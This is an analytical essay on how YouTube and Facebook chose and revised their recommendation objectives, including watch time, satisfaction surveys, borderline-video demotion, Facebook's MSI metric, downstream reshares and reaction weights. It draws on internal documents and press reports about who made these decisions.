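Goodrow draws on his own experience to argue against pure watch time. In the 2021 post, he admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and says that YouTube did not want viewers to regret their time. *Stretch* dates the use of satisfaction in recommendations to "as early as 2015". Neither account says who proposed or approved the change, or how it affected watch time. In 2015 the company was still working toward its goal of a billion hours, so it had changed what the recommender optimized while keeping the old goal metric.

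YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only videos rated four or five stars count toward "valued watchtime". Since few people respond, YouTube trains a model on the ratings it has to predict how everyone else would have rated the videos.

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google built such a model for an unnamed large commercial recommender. The model takes in facts about the user (recent activity, favorite topics), the item (its topic, age and popularity) and the context (device, time of day). A neural network uses these to predict a rating, and training brings its predictions closer to the real answers. The recommender then combines the predicted rating with predictions of engagement to rank items.

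Only about 2 percent of the people who saw a survey responded, and response rates rose with satisfaction scores. A model trained only on these answers will therefore tend to overestimate how satisfied people are, especially in groups that rarely respond.

Christakopoulou and colleagues correct for this by training the network to also predict the probability that a given person will respond. They weight each answer by one divided by that probability. In an invented example, suppose YouTube shows 10,000 surveys in the afternoon and 10,000 after midnight. In the afternoon, 80 percent of viewers are satisfied and 3 percent respond, which gives 300 answers, 240 of them favorable. After midnight, 40 percent are satisfied and 1 percent respond, which gives 100 answers, 40 of them favorable. Of all the answers, 70 percent are favorable. Weighting counts each afternoon answer as about 33 people and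 each midnight answer as 100, which lowers the estimate to the true figure of 60 percent.

In live tests, the corrected model reduced unsatisfying engagement, most of all among people who seldom answered surveys. But the method can correct only for differences recorded in the data. If the unhappy midnight viewers are less likely to respond than the happy ones, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups, the estimate will still be too high. Very large weights also make the results erratic, so Christakopoulou and colleagues cap them and accept some bias.

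Goodrow writes that YouTube checks its predictions against survey answers that it holds back from training. This is a sensible test of the model, but the answers come only from people who chose to respond, so it gives little evidence about those who didn't. A/B tests don't solve the problem either. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that random assignment doesn't remove non-response bias when answers are optional. If a new version of the site annoys people so much that they stop filling in surveys, its average rating could go up.

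### Borderline videos

Surveys can't detect every kind of harm, even if everyone answers them. Goodrow gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which YouTube would still rather not recommend. A satisfaction score measures what a video does for the person watching it, while the objection to these videos is mostly that they are false and can affect people other than the viewer.

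Staff had raised the problem years earlier. Bloomberg's April 2019 report, printed in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant* (2019), draws on more than twenty current and recent employees, most of them unnamed. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, spoke openly. Before leaving, he had proposed a middle category for videos that barely stayed within the rules. Users could still upload and watch these videos, but YouTube would not recommend them. The idea went to the head of YouTube policy, and YouTube turned it down.

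Bloomberg also reports that in February 2018, after a video calling survivors of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors" reached YouTube's trending page, management rejected a suggestion from policy staff to limit that page's recommendations to vetted news sources. Bloomberg's source did not know why, but said YouTube was trying to increase viewing of news at the time. It also reports that around then, another employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category to show that it would rank among the site's most popular, alongside music and sports. A person familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing this.

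Wojcicki had a proposal rejected too, by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In October 2017 she asked Google's leaders to approve Project Bean, a plan to pay creators according to how much people watched their videos, whether or not ads ran on them. Two people told Bloomberg that Pichai worried it would make filter bubbles worse, while a third said the company shelved it because it would complicate payments. If the first explanation is right, someone above YouTube's management stopped YouTube from making its business depend even more on engagement.

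YouTube disputed Bloomberg's account. A spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else and said it had spent two years working on its content problems, with more than 30 policy updates in 2018 alone. She also said that since 2017 it had recommended videos using a metric called "responsibility", which included satisfaction surveys. The company would not describe the metric in full. Fortune (2019) asked whether YouTube had abandoned watch time and got no answer. The metric's name is confusing because, as the flat-Earth example shows, a video can satisfy viewers without being a responsible recommendation.

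By then YouTube had adopted something close to Zunger's idea. In January 2019, *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube* announced that the company would reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos, such as those promoting a phony miracle cure. Human evaluators rate videos and channels against public guidelines, with help from doctors on medical topics. YouTube trains classifiers on these ratings, applies them to the whole site, and demotes whatever they label as borderline. Demotion can override clicks, watch time and surveys. YouTube has not named the person who approved this policy.

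YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reports that watch time from recommendations of borderline videos fell by more than 50 percent in the United States by June. In December, YouTube (2019) reported a 70 percent fall from January to a four-week average from September and October. That figure excludes recommendations from channels people subscribe to, and it depends on YouTube's own judgment of what is borderline. The loss in total watch time must have been small, because YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (2019) reports that these videos made up a fraction of 1 percent of American viewing, less than meditation videos did.

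### What YouTube says now

Goodrow, by then a vice president of engineering, defended the system before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, in a case about social media addiction. "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," he said (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026). He said it was designed to give people the most value, and that YouTube wanted them to find what they wanted to watch "as quickly as possible". He defended the billion-hour goal as a measure of that value (Dinzeo, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, 2026). In 2011 he had argued for the ten-minute bow tie video. The two positions are compatible if he meant that people should start watching quickly and then stay, but a jury could understandably think he had changed his mind. The jury awarded $6 million in the case, in which Meta was also a defendant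 (Landes, *What YouTube Knew About Your Kids And What Parents Need to Know*).

Internal documents from related lawsuits suggest that YouTube still had usage goals after the billion-hour target. The campaign group Tech Oversight collected excerpts in *YouTube* (2026), with hostile commentary. In a 2019 strategy paper, YouTube staff wrote that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned with our efforts to improve digital wellbeing". In 2021, someone on the digital wellbeing project said the team had looked into helping people with late-night use, but that it "wasn't as high a ROI" as other projects. Google complained of "cherry-picked, decade-old excerpts" in a statement carried by Newswav. The excerpts are selected, but these two are less than a decade old.

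It is still unclear who can change the objective. Neal Mohan is now chief executive, and Goodrow speaks for the recommender in court. Paul Covington, a senior Google engineer who worked on the recommender, said at a 2017 conference that the choice of metric was "kind of a product decision" that product staff made and engineers carried out. Since then, YouTube has begun using software agents to propose new reward definitions, as described earlier. *YouTube Says Bigger Thumbnails Drove More Long-Form Views* (Southern, 2026) reports that Todd Beaupré of YouTube explained the success of a redesigned homepage in 2026 in terms of engagement with longer videos.

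### Ownership or revenue

The 2012 change worked in that misleading videos became less prominent and viewing grew. One explanation is that the same people controlled both the metric and the product. Goodrow ran recommendations, his superiors ran YouTube, and the skeptics at Google Search had no veto. The change didn't require a bargain between departments, like the one Google's search and advertising teams struck in 2019. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, later backed the billion-hour goal in front of the staff who doubted it.

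The other explanation is that watch time was good for business. Goodrow told Business Insider that longer viewing would let YouTube show more ads, and *Stretch* describes a circle in which watch time brings in advertising, which attracts creators, who attract viewers. YouTube's leaders were giving up some revenue in the spring of 2012 to earn more later. Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, and a company that earns more when people watch longer has less reason to look for addiction.

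Single ownership can't be the whole explanation, because YouTube also had it in 2016, when it refused Zunger's proposal. Revenue doesn't explain that refusal very well. According to Goodrow, many advertisers avoid borderline videos, so the videos earn YouTube little and demoting them turned out to cost little. YouTube's leaders may not have known this in 2016. They were also in the last year of a race for watch time, and Wojcicki liked to compare the site to a library. Any of these could have been reason enough to refuse.

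Most likely, unified control let YouTube move quickly and persist through a terrible first day, and the prospect of more advertising made its leaders willing to try. The later changes fit this explanation. The change to tabloid videos reduced watch time by half a percent for a few weeks, and Goodrow says of the borderline policy that "responsibility is good for business". A real test would be a change that helped viewers but permanently reduced watch time or revenue. Helping people stop watching at night might have been one, but YouTube's wellbeing team put other projects first.

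## Facebook: the chief executive's decision on reshared posts

Mark Zuckerberg could overrule everyone at Facebook, unlike Google's search and advertising executives, who had to bargain because neither side could overrule the other. He was chief executive and chairman, and he held more than 55 percent of the voting shares, as the former employee Frances Haugen told the U.S. Senate in October 2021. In April 2020, staff asked him to remove a term from the formula that ranked Facebook's News Feed because they had found that it helped false posts spread. He was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced the metric they were trying to correct.

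Outsiders know about this decision because Haugen copied internal documents before she left the company in May 2021. Hagey and Horwitz used them to reconstruct the dispute in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published in the Wall Street Journal that September. Haugen wanted to expose what she saw as wrongdoing, so the documents probably show critical employees more often than contented ones.

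### Why Facebook changed its metric

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced a new goal for Facebook's product managers. Until then their job had been to show each user relevant posts, and now it was to get friends and relatives to interact more with one another. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but thought the time they did spend would be more valuable.

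The internal documents also show a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer personal posts for years, whatever the company tried. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never fully explained the decline, according to a data scientist's 2020 memo, but they came to blame it partly on the amount of video and other professional content in the feed. An employee in a training video gave both reasons for the change: the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Both motives support the same change as long as more interaction makes people happier; otherwise, the company has to choose between them.

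Facebook called its new metric *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI, and gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

A reaction is an emoji such as a heart or an angry face. The angry face later caused a separate dispute. Facebook also applied multipliers that depended on whether the people interacting were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

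A hypothetical holiday photo gets 80 likes, 4 reactions and 2 significant comments, for 80 + 20 + 60 = 160 points. A hypothetical article about immigration gets 10 likes, 10 reactions and 8 significant comments, for 10 + 50 + 240 = 300 points. The article scores nearly twice as much with about a third as many interactions, and it would score the same if all eight comments were insults. Even if a multiplier halved the value of its comments because strangers wrote them, the article would still score higher than the photo, with 180 points.

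MSI was both a goal metric for staff and the objective of the ranking system, which arranged the News Feed to maximize it. YouTube kept its staff goal and its ranking objective somewhat separate when it added satisfaction to its recommender while working toward a billion hours of watch time.

The change worked as a business measure. Tests in August 2018, about eight months after the change, showed that comments were still declining, but more slowly, and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Time spent on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users told data scientists in repeated surveys that summer that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

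### Complaints from publishers and parties

In 2018, Facebook analyzed internally whether its platform rewarded outrage. The more negative comments a post drew, the more likely people were to click on its link, according to TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation*. That is only a correlation, since shocking news may attract both clicks and angry comments. But a ranking system that promotes posts with many comments will show such posts to more people whether or not the comments cause the clicks.

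In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive content from publishers was going viral. One of his examples was a BuzzFeed list that made fun of things white people say. It received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had qualified as significant, they alone would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform", while their articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach readers.

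Peretti had a reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of 2018. Other publishers had lost far more, as Facebook had warned them they might. But he was objecting to one of his own successes, which makes his account of the incentive more believable. Facebook's data scientists cited it in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They thought the heavy weight on reshared material caused the problem, and noted that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

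Political parties described the same incentive. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 percent negative, and explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The parties may have wanted to blame the algorithm for their own behavior, but their accounts also reflected badly on them.

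Figures from outside the company are less helpful. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent over 15 months. But its count began with the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, before Facebook changed its metric. Those clashes could account for much of the increase.

Staff did revise MSI during these years, but filtering comments could not fix a problem that came from reshares. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists internal notes about excluding bullying, engagement bait and spammy comments from the metric, and about whether sticker-only comments should get fewer points. These notes complicate Haugen's statement to senators that the metric treated bullying and hate speech in comments as meaningful.

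### Ranking a post by what happens after a reshare

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. For example, if Ana posts a video and her friend Ben reshares it, the video is a deep reshare when it reaches Ben's friend Carla, who has never heard of Ana. The data scientist argued that harmful posts could go viral this way before Facebook could catch them. He also said publishers and political operatives were relying more on negativity because of the changes that favored reshares.

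Facebook's data scientists later focused on a part of the ranking formula called *downstream MSI*, which predicted how much people would comment on or share a post as it passed along a chain of reshares. A high prediction made the post more likely to appear in a user's feed.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect of the downstream term. Facebook predicts that Carla's own reactions to a neighbor's photo will be worth 3 points on average, and that reactions from people who see it through her will add 0.5. For a rumor about a politician, it predicts 2 points from Carla and 4 from the people who see it through her. With the downstream term, the rumor scores 6 and the photo 3.5, so Carla sees the rumor first. Without it, the rumor scores 2 and the photo 3, so she sees the photo first. The term can put a post at the top of Carla's feed because of how strangers are expected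 to react to it, which is far from the purpose Zuckerberg announced in 2018.

Early tests showed that giving downstream MSI a smaller role for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Haugen told senators that it came when rioting began that summer, but staff were already asking to expand it in April, so the spring date is more likely to be right. Hagey and Horwitz do not name the person who approved the change.

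Because the change applied to only two subjects, a classifier had to recognize posts about them, and it missed many. Haugen testified that 80 to 90 percent of this sensitive content still went through the old ranking. In the internal post *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a Facebook team working on violence in unstable countries wrote that it wanted to remove the term from all content, partly because the civic classifier did not cover many of those countries well. The team also thought a general rule would be easier to defend than judgments about individual posts.

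It planned to compare this with two other ways of slowing viral posts during a crisis. One would slow posts that were moving quickly from person to person, and the other would demote posts that people had reshared at least twice. Each change would apply to 1 percent of users for a month in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, and another 1 percent would be a control group. The announcement is dated early March without a year, so the test may have come before the April 2020 meeting or well after it.

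### The April 2020 meeting

Anna Stepanov led a team in Facebook's integrity division that worked on false and divisive content. In April 2020 she presented several proposals to Zuckerberg. One would have ended the boost from downstream MSI more widely. Facebook had already ended it for civic and health posts, and was also ending it in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

Stepanov described Zuckerberg's answer in a memo to colleagues. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote. He was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The memo is a subordinate's summary, so Zuckerberg may have put it differently or given reasons she left out. It is still better evidence than most outsiders get, because she wrote it soon afterwards for colleagues who had to act on it.

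TIME describes what appears to be the same meeting, based on a presentation titled "Big ideas to reduce prevalence of bad content". Some of the ideas were already in use, others were being tested, and a few were early concepts the team wanted permission to explore. One of the early concepts was to demote pages that practiced "manufactured virality", meaning they built large audiences by copying posts that had already gone viral elsewhere. Such pages often switched to misinformation or scams once they had enough followers. They accounted for 19 percent of all views of pages' posts but 64 percent of views of pages' misinformation. By these figures, a view of one of their posts was about seven and a half times as likely to be of misinformation as a view of another page's post.

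According to the presentation, acting against these pages would not reduce daily visits or the number of likes on other content. But after hearing Zuckerberg's feedback, the team wrote that it was "deprioritizing" the work in favor of projects with a "clearer integrity impact". Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told TIME that researchers had pursued the idea, found no significant impact in their first results, and were free to continue.

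That explanation is only partly convincing. According to the presentation, more research was needed, and demoting the pages where misinformation appeared might not reduce it much, since other pages could pick up the same stories. But staff were asking for permission to do that research, so a lack of evidence was a poor reason to give it a lower priority. Some researchers had also noted that a crackdown might reduce MSI. TIME doesn't report whether Zuckerberg heard this or cared.

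He approved several other proposals, including "personalized demotions", which lower a post in particular users' feeds based on those users' feedback. This probably reduces engagement less than removing a term from everyone's ranking, because it mainly affects posts that the user has shown signs of disliking. It also leaves the general objective unchanged.

Haugen gave senators a harsher version of the decision. She said Zuckerberg had refused to remove downstream MSI, even in countries at risk of violence, if this had "any impact" on the overall metric. Hagey and Horwitz give a more precise account, quoting Stepanov's memo directly. His phrase was "material tradeoff", and they report that Facebook was already making the change in some of those countries. Haugen also suggested that Zuckerberg refused because employees' bonuses depended on MSI, though she stressed that this was only her interpretation.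 If she is right, a fall in MSI would have cost many employees money, including people whose cooperation the integrity team needed.

### What the condition ruled out

Stepanov's team believed some of the interactions counted in MSI were bad for users. If the team was right, a successful correction would eliminate some of those interactions and lower MSI. Under Zuckerberg's condition, that was a reason not to launch.

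Suppose a group of users generates 100 points of MSI a day, and 20 of those points come from quarrels and false stories that the users would rather not have seen. A correction that removes half of the bad points and one good point lowers MSI to 89. A clumsy change that removes 11 good points and no bad ones also lowers it to 89, so the drop in MSI is the same for both. If 60 of the 100 points were bad, the same correction would lower MSI by 31, so it becomes harder for a correction to meet the condition as the proxy gets worse.

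The word "material" in the condition allowed for a small loss in MSI. People who see fewer reshares might comment on their friends' posts instead, so MSI might have recovered in a long enough test, as watch time did after YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos.

Zuckerberg also had a business reason to protect MSI, because daily use had mostly improved after Facebook adopted it. But he could have asked the team to protect daily use directly, by setting a limit on lost visits. Unlike MSI, that limit would not have counted every angry comment as a benefit. Facebook was already surveying people about the quality of their feeds, and it could have used those surveys to judge changes too. In the experiment planned for high-risk countries, staff intended to measure inflammatory content, misinformation and "essential content" alongside MSI and sessions. Those measures are more sensible,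 although somebody would still have had to decide how much MSI to give up for a given reduction in misinformation.

His condition was close to normal practice. Krishna Gade, who managed News Feed's engineers from 2016 to 2018, described the routine in an article carried by downes.ca. Engineers tried each new model on a small group of users and discarded it if likes, comments and shares fell too far. Every few days, they also got an alert that a metric of this kind had dropped, and they looked for the cause. This routine works for catching faulty models, but it gave the wrong answer for Stepanov's team, which was questioning the metric itself.

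Haugen told senators that at Facebook "the metrics make the decision", but that relying on metrics was itself a decision, for which Zuckerberg was responsible. He had announced the goal behind MSI, he decided how much MSI the company could sacrifice, and he heard the request for an exception. The team brought him its evidence. Like the informed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, he followed his own preference and kept MSI. No one inside the company could take the dispute any further.

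### A narrower change in 2021

In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after the meeting, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw News Feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

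The integrity staff had been saying much of this since 2018. Two things had changed since then. User surveys had prompted a broader effort to show people less politics, and the company had faced heavy criticism over how protesters used Facebook before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The surveys gave management a measure of users' wishes that did not depend on MSI. It is impossible to say how much the surveys mattered compared with the criticism, because both were reasons for the same change.

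The 2021 change went further than removing downstream MSI in one respect, because it also reduced the weight on a user's own predicted comments. But it was a set of tests limited to political posts. False stories about crime or celebrities could still benefit from comments and reshares, and so could any political post the classifier missed.

### The company's answer

Facebook defended MSI in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal memo that prepared employees for questions from friends and family. According to Fortune (2021), Nick Clegg, the vice president of policy and public affairs, wrote the memo and sent it two days before Haugen appeared on *60 Minutes*.

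Clegg wrote that research on well-being had largely driven the 2018 change and that Facebook had refined the metric since then. He conceded that people were now more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, but he argued that a ranking change could not explain polarization. He wrote that polarization in the United States had been rising for decades before social media existed, and that it had fallen in some countries where many people used Facebook. He added that divisive posts and misinformation also spread through messaging apps that have no ranking.

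These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization. The integrity staff had claimed only that the formula made false and angry posts more common on Facebook, which Clegg partly conceded in his remark about the uncle. He also said that hate speech was down to about 0.05 percent on the platform, but Facebook bans hate speech, so that figure doesn't cover much of what worried Peretti and the Polish parties, which the rules allowed.

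Other company statements are harder to reconcile with Stepanov's memo. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, said the company had never "prioritized engagement over safety", according to MPR News' *People or profit?* (2021). Facebook had accepted some risk to engagement for civic and health posts and in a few dangerous places. Elsewhere, Zuckerberg's condition put MSI first whenever a change would materially reduce it. In CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, another spokeswoman, Lena Pietsch, said that if research had found "an exact solution" to these problems, the industry would have solved them long ago. Stepanov's team had only a partial solution, but Facebook already considered it good enough to use for some posts.

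Backstrom's defense, as he told Hagey and Horwitz, was that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had an integrity team to track down and reduce the problems for this reason. Under this arrangement, one group chooses the objective and another handles the problems that result. This works as long as the trouble comes from particular posts or pages, which the integrity team can demote. When the team concludes that the objective itself is causing the trouble, it needs permission to change an objective that belongs to other people, whose success depends on it. Haugen complained to senators that growth projects regularly undid integrity work because the two parts of the company had so little contact.

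### An experiment without reshares

*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from the 2020 US election that directly tested the integrity team's earlier diagnosis. Among American users who had agreed to participate, a randomly chosen group had no reshared posts in their feeds for three months.

People without reshares saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, which supports the team's claim about what reshares brought into the feed. These users also clicked and reacted less overall, so Zuckerberg had reason to expect that weakening reshares would reduce engagement somewhat. But the experiment removed every reshare, which is far more drastic than removing one term that favors posts likely to spread, so it can't show how much MSI would have fallen under Stepanov's proposal or whether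 the loss would have been material.

Users without reshares also knew less about the news by the end of the experiment, although it is uncertain how far this would apply to all users. Reshares evidently carried useful information as well as bad, and a team that measured only misinformation would have missed the loss. The experiment had no significant effect on political polarization or on any measure of individual political attitudes, contrary to what Guess and colleagues had expected.

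*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes an experiment during the same election that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 percent on both platforms, again with no measurable effect on attitudes. It also found that the average user saw little from such sources, while a few people saw a great deal. An average over all participants could therefore hide an effect on the heaviest consumers, though it makes a large effect on typical users unlikely.

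Together the experiments are good evidence that removing reshares from someone's feed for a few months does not make that person less partisan. They provide less evidence about the other harms that worried the integrity staff. Both experiments took place around an American election, when Facebook had emergency limits on some risky content, so even people with ordinary feeds may have seen less of it than usual. The staff also worried about places like Ethiopia and Myanmar, where a false rumor might lead to violence without changing anyone's political opinions.

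Changing some users' feeds also could not test what Peretti and the Polish party had described, because publishers and politicians write for the whole audience. If a few thousand Poles stopped seeing reshares, a party would have no reason to write kinder posts, because millions of others would still see and spread the nasty ones. Measuring that effect would require changing the ranking for a whole country and then watching what its parties and newspapers wrote. Facebook did demote deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and an employee commenting on the experiment for high-risk countries said this had reduced inflammatory content. But the demotion could have done that by showing people fewer such posts, even if people kept writing them as before.

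## Facebook: reaction weights, policy vetoes and temporary election changes

Zuckerberg decided the dispute over reshares himself. It is much harder to tell who settled another dispute at Facebook, a three-year argument about how many points an angry-face reaction should earn a post. The documents Haugen copied show fairly well what staff knew and when, but her lawyers removed most employees' names before giving the documents to Congress.

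### What an angry face was worth

In February 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Merrill and Oremus traced the reactions' ranking weights in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Washington Post, 2021). In the table, a like is worth 1 point. The last column gives the points an invented post would get from 100 likes and 40 angry reactions, ignoring everything else in the formula.

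| Date | Angry | Other reactions | Points for the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 300 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 260 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 160 |
| September 2020 | 0 | Love 2, the rest between 1 and 2 | 100 |

A quieter post with 200 likes and no reactions would have ranked below this one until 2020, and above it afterwards.

Facebook set the first weights in a hurry when it drew up a plan for its new metric, MSI, in December 2017, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Staff reasoned that an emoji takes one more step than a like, so it probably reflects a stronger feeling. Facebook also tended to set very high weights on new features that it wanted people to use. This made the weights unreliable from the start, because a weight chosen to promote a button doesn't measure how much users value the posts they click it on. In public, the company told Mashable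 that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

Before the launch, one employee asked in a message reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021) whether the weight would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". For example, a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while a story about one political figure punching another would get angry faces and perhaps five times the distribution. A colleague replied that this was possible, but it was only a hunch then, and Facebook went ahead. Facebook lowered the weight of all the reactions to four in 2018, but it isn't clear who proposed this or why.

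In April 2019 a Facebook employee was collecting signs that political figures were using the angry reaction as a weapon, and Facebook began to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Gizmodo lists an internal launch document about using predicted anger to reduce the effect of angry reactions on ranking, which may describe the same measure. Merrill and Oremus could not establish how widely Facebook used the demotion or whether it worked.

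There was reason to doubt that it did. A data scientist discovered that year that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, so halving its score would push it well down the feed. But a few posts scored as much as a billion, and halving their scores still left them at the top.

By July 2019 staff were circulating a proposal to cut the ranking weight of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero. In November a study found that angry, haha and wow were more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news than on other posts about civic life and health. This was only a correlation, and people also click "angry" on accurate reports of terrible events. But a correlation is enough to cause harm in ranking, because if bad posts attract more of a reaction, rewarding that reaction promotes them.

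A version from late 2019 would have kept the weights for the love and sad reactions at four and lowered those for the other three. An employee called it an easy fix, with "fewer policy concerns" than trying to detect toxic comments. But it required senior managers to accept that different reactions could have different values, and Facebook dropped the plan to apply it worldwide at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", referring to caution about passing judgment on people's emotions. Facebook decided to lower the weights for all the reactions together instead.

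Some employees had defended anger in these discussions. One called it a "core human emotion", and another noted that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. These are good reasons not to suppress such posts, but they don't explain why an angry face should count for four times as much as a like. Facebook had already put a value on emotions by choosing that weight. An angry face could also mean that the user disliked the post. Zuckerberg had once told a user who wanted a dislike button to use the angry face, but the ranking system responded to those clicks by ranking similar posts higher.

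Further research in 2020 found that users consistently disliked angry reactions on their own posts, and an internal report that July found angry and haha reactions "highly prevalent" on misinformation and toxic posts. In September Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero and raised that of love to two. Merrill and Oremus report that sad also went up to two, though another account of the documents puts it at one. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments, so a comment consisting of one full stop was no longer worth 15 likes.

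The internal announcement said staff probably would not have to restate their goals, but could discuss doing so if the metrics jumped a lot. Correcting a weight could therefore change how well a team appeared to be doing even if users did nothing differently.

Facebook's data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and one document showed no effect on how active they were. Several weights changed at once, so the angry face's weight may not explain all of the improvement. The lack of effect on activity is not very surprising. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. Even at a weight of 1.5, angry faces supplied less than 1 percent of the points from those three buttons. Removing those points would hardly affect most posts, but could greatly affect the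 few that drew most of the angry reactions.

The correction did not reduce activity, so it would probably have met even the condition Zuckerberg set for the reshare proposal in April 2020. Facebook still took 14 months from the first proposal to make it. An A/B test in the summer of 2019 might have shown managers that they would lose little activity.

### Did Facebook favor anger?

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Washington Post's headline and an illustration suggest Facebook deliberately valued anger above happier responses, although love and haha had the same weight as anger. The Post article mentions the equal weights at the start but then concentrates on anger, and Techdirt's writer admits missing the point on first reading. The writer also complains that the Post buried the steps Facebook took to correct the problem.

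The first complaint is fair. Nothing in the documents suggests that anyone at Facebook set out to promote anger. The company gave five reaction buttons the same weight and either failed to consider or decided to tolerate how this would promote posts that drew angry reactions.

The second is weaker, and Techdirt's suggested rewrite wrongly makes Facebook look quicker than it was. In the rewrite, Facebook realized in 2018 that anger was a problem and cut only that reaction's weight to four. Merrill and Oremus report that the company cut the weights of all the reactions equally. Facebook first targeted anger in particular with the demotion of April 2019, and it did not give the angry reaction its own weight until September 2020. These dates support Oremus's reply to critics that the larger story is how arbitrary early choices become the status quo.

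### The public policy team

Facebook's public policy team, which dealt with governments and lobbied them, also reviewed changes to ranking. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal memo written in December 2020 by a departing data scientist, says that the communications and public policy teams routinely advised on enforcing rules, writing new ones and designing algorithms, and that they "often block changes" that could harm powerful political actors. Public policy staff helped review all significant launches in News Feed and recommendations, and took a particular interest in the effects on politicians and large news sources.

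This is the account of one employee, who was arguing for a "firewall" between content decisions and the people responsible for relations with governments. But he gave examples, such as the company turning down changes to group recommendations in July 2020 because some producers would have noticed a drop in traffic and might have accused Facebook of bias during the election. He also quoted colleagues and a former Facebook head of security who had made similar complaints.

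Other documents describe similar refusals. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) quotes an August 2019 post about an update meant to favor high-quality news. Facebook had asked users which sources they trusted, but decided not to reduce low-quality news because "some quarters" might see anti-conservative bias. A year later, the public relations department and News Feed's policy team apparently rejected a proposal to show people less from highly partisan pages. According to the document, they expected "certain political entities" to accuse Facebook of bias.

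*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports two more cases, citing people familiar with the discussions. Policy executives vetoed a plan to notify everyone who had interacted with a false story, because more of the notices would have gone to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Staff also built a classifier for "hate bait", posts that break no rule but provoke many hateful comments. After the policy team found that it would mainly affect right-wing publishers, Facebook used it only in groups, not on pages.

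Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, disputed both accounts. He said the notices had worked less well than staff hoped. He argued that applying the classifier to pages could punish publishers for their followers' behavior and would let an opponent reduce a page's reach by filling it with vile comments. His objection to the classifier is serious. BuzzFeed's list about white people, for instance, drew thousands of hostile comments, and a demotion based on comments might have treated it much like deliberate provocation. But a valid technical objection doesn't show that the policy team had no influence.

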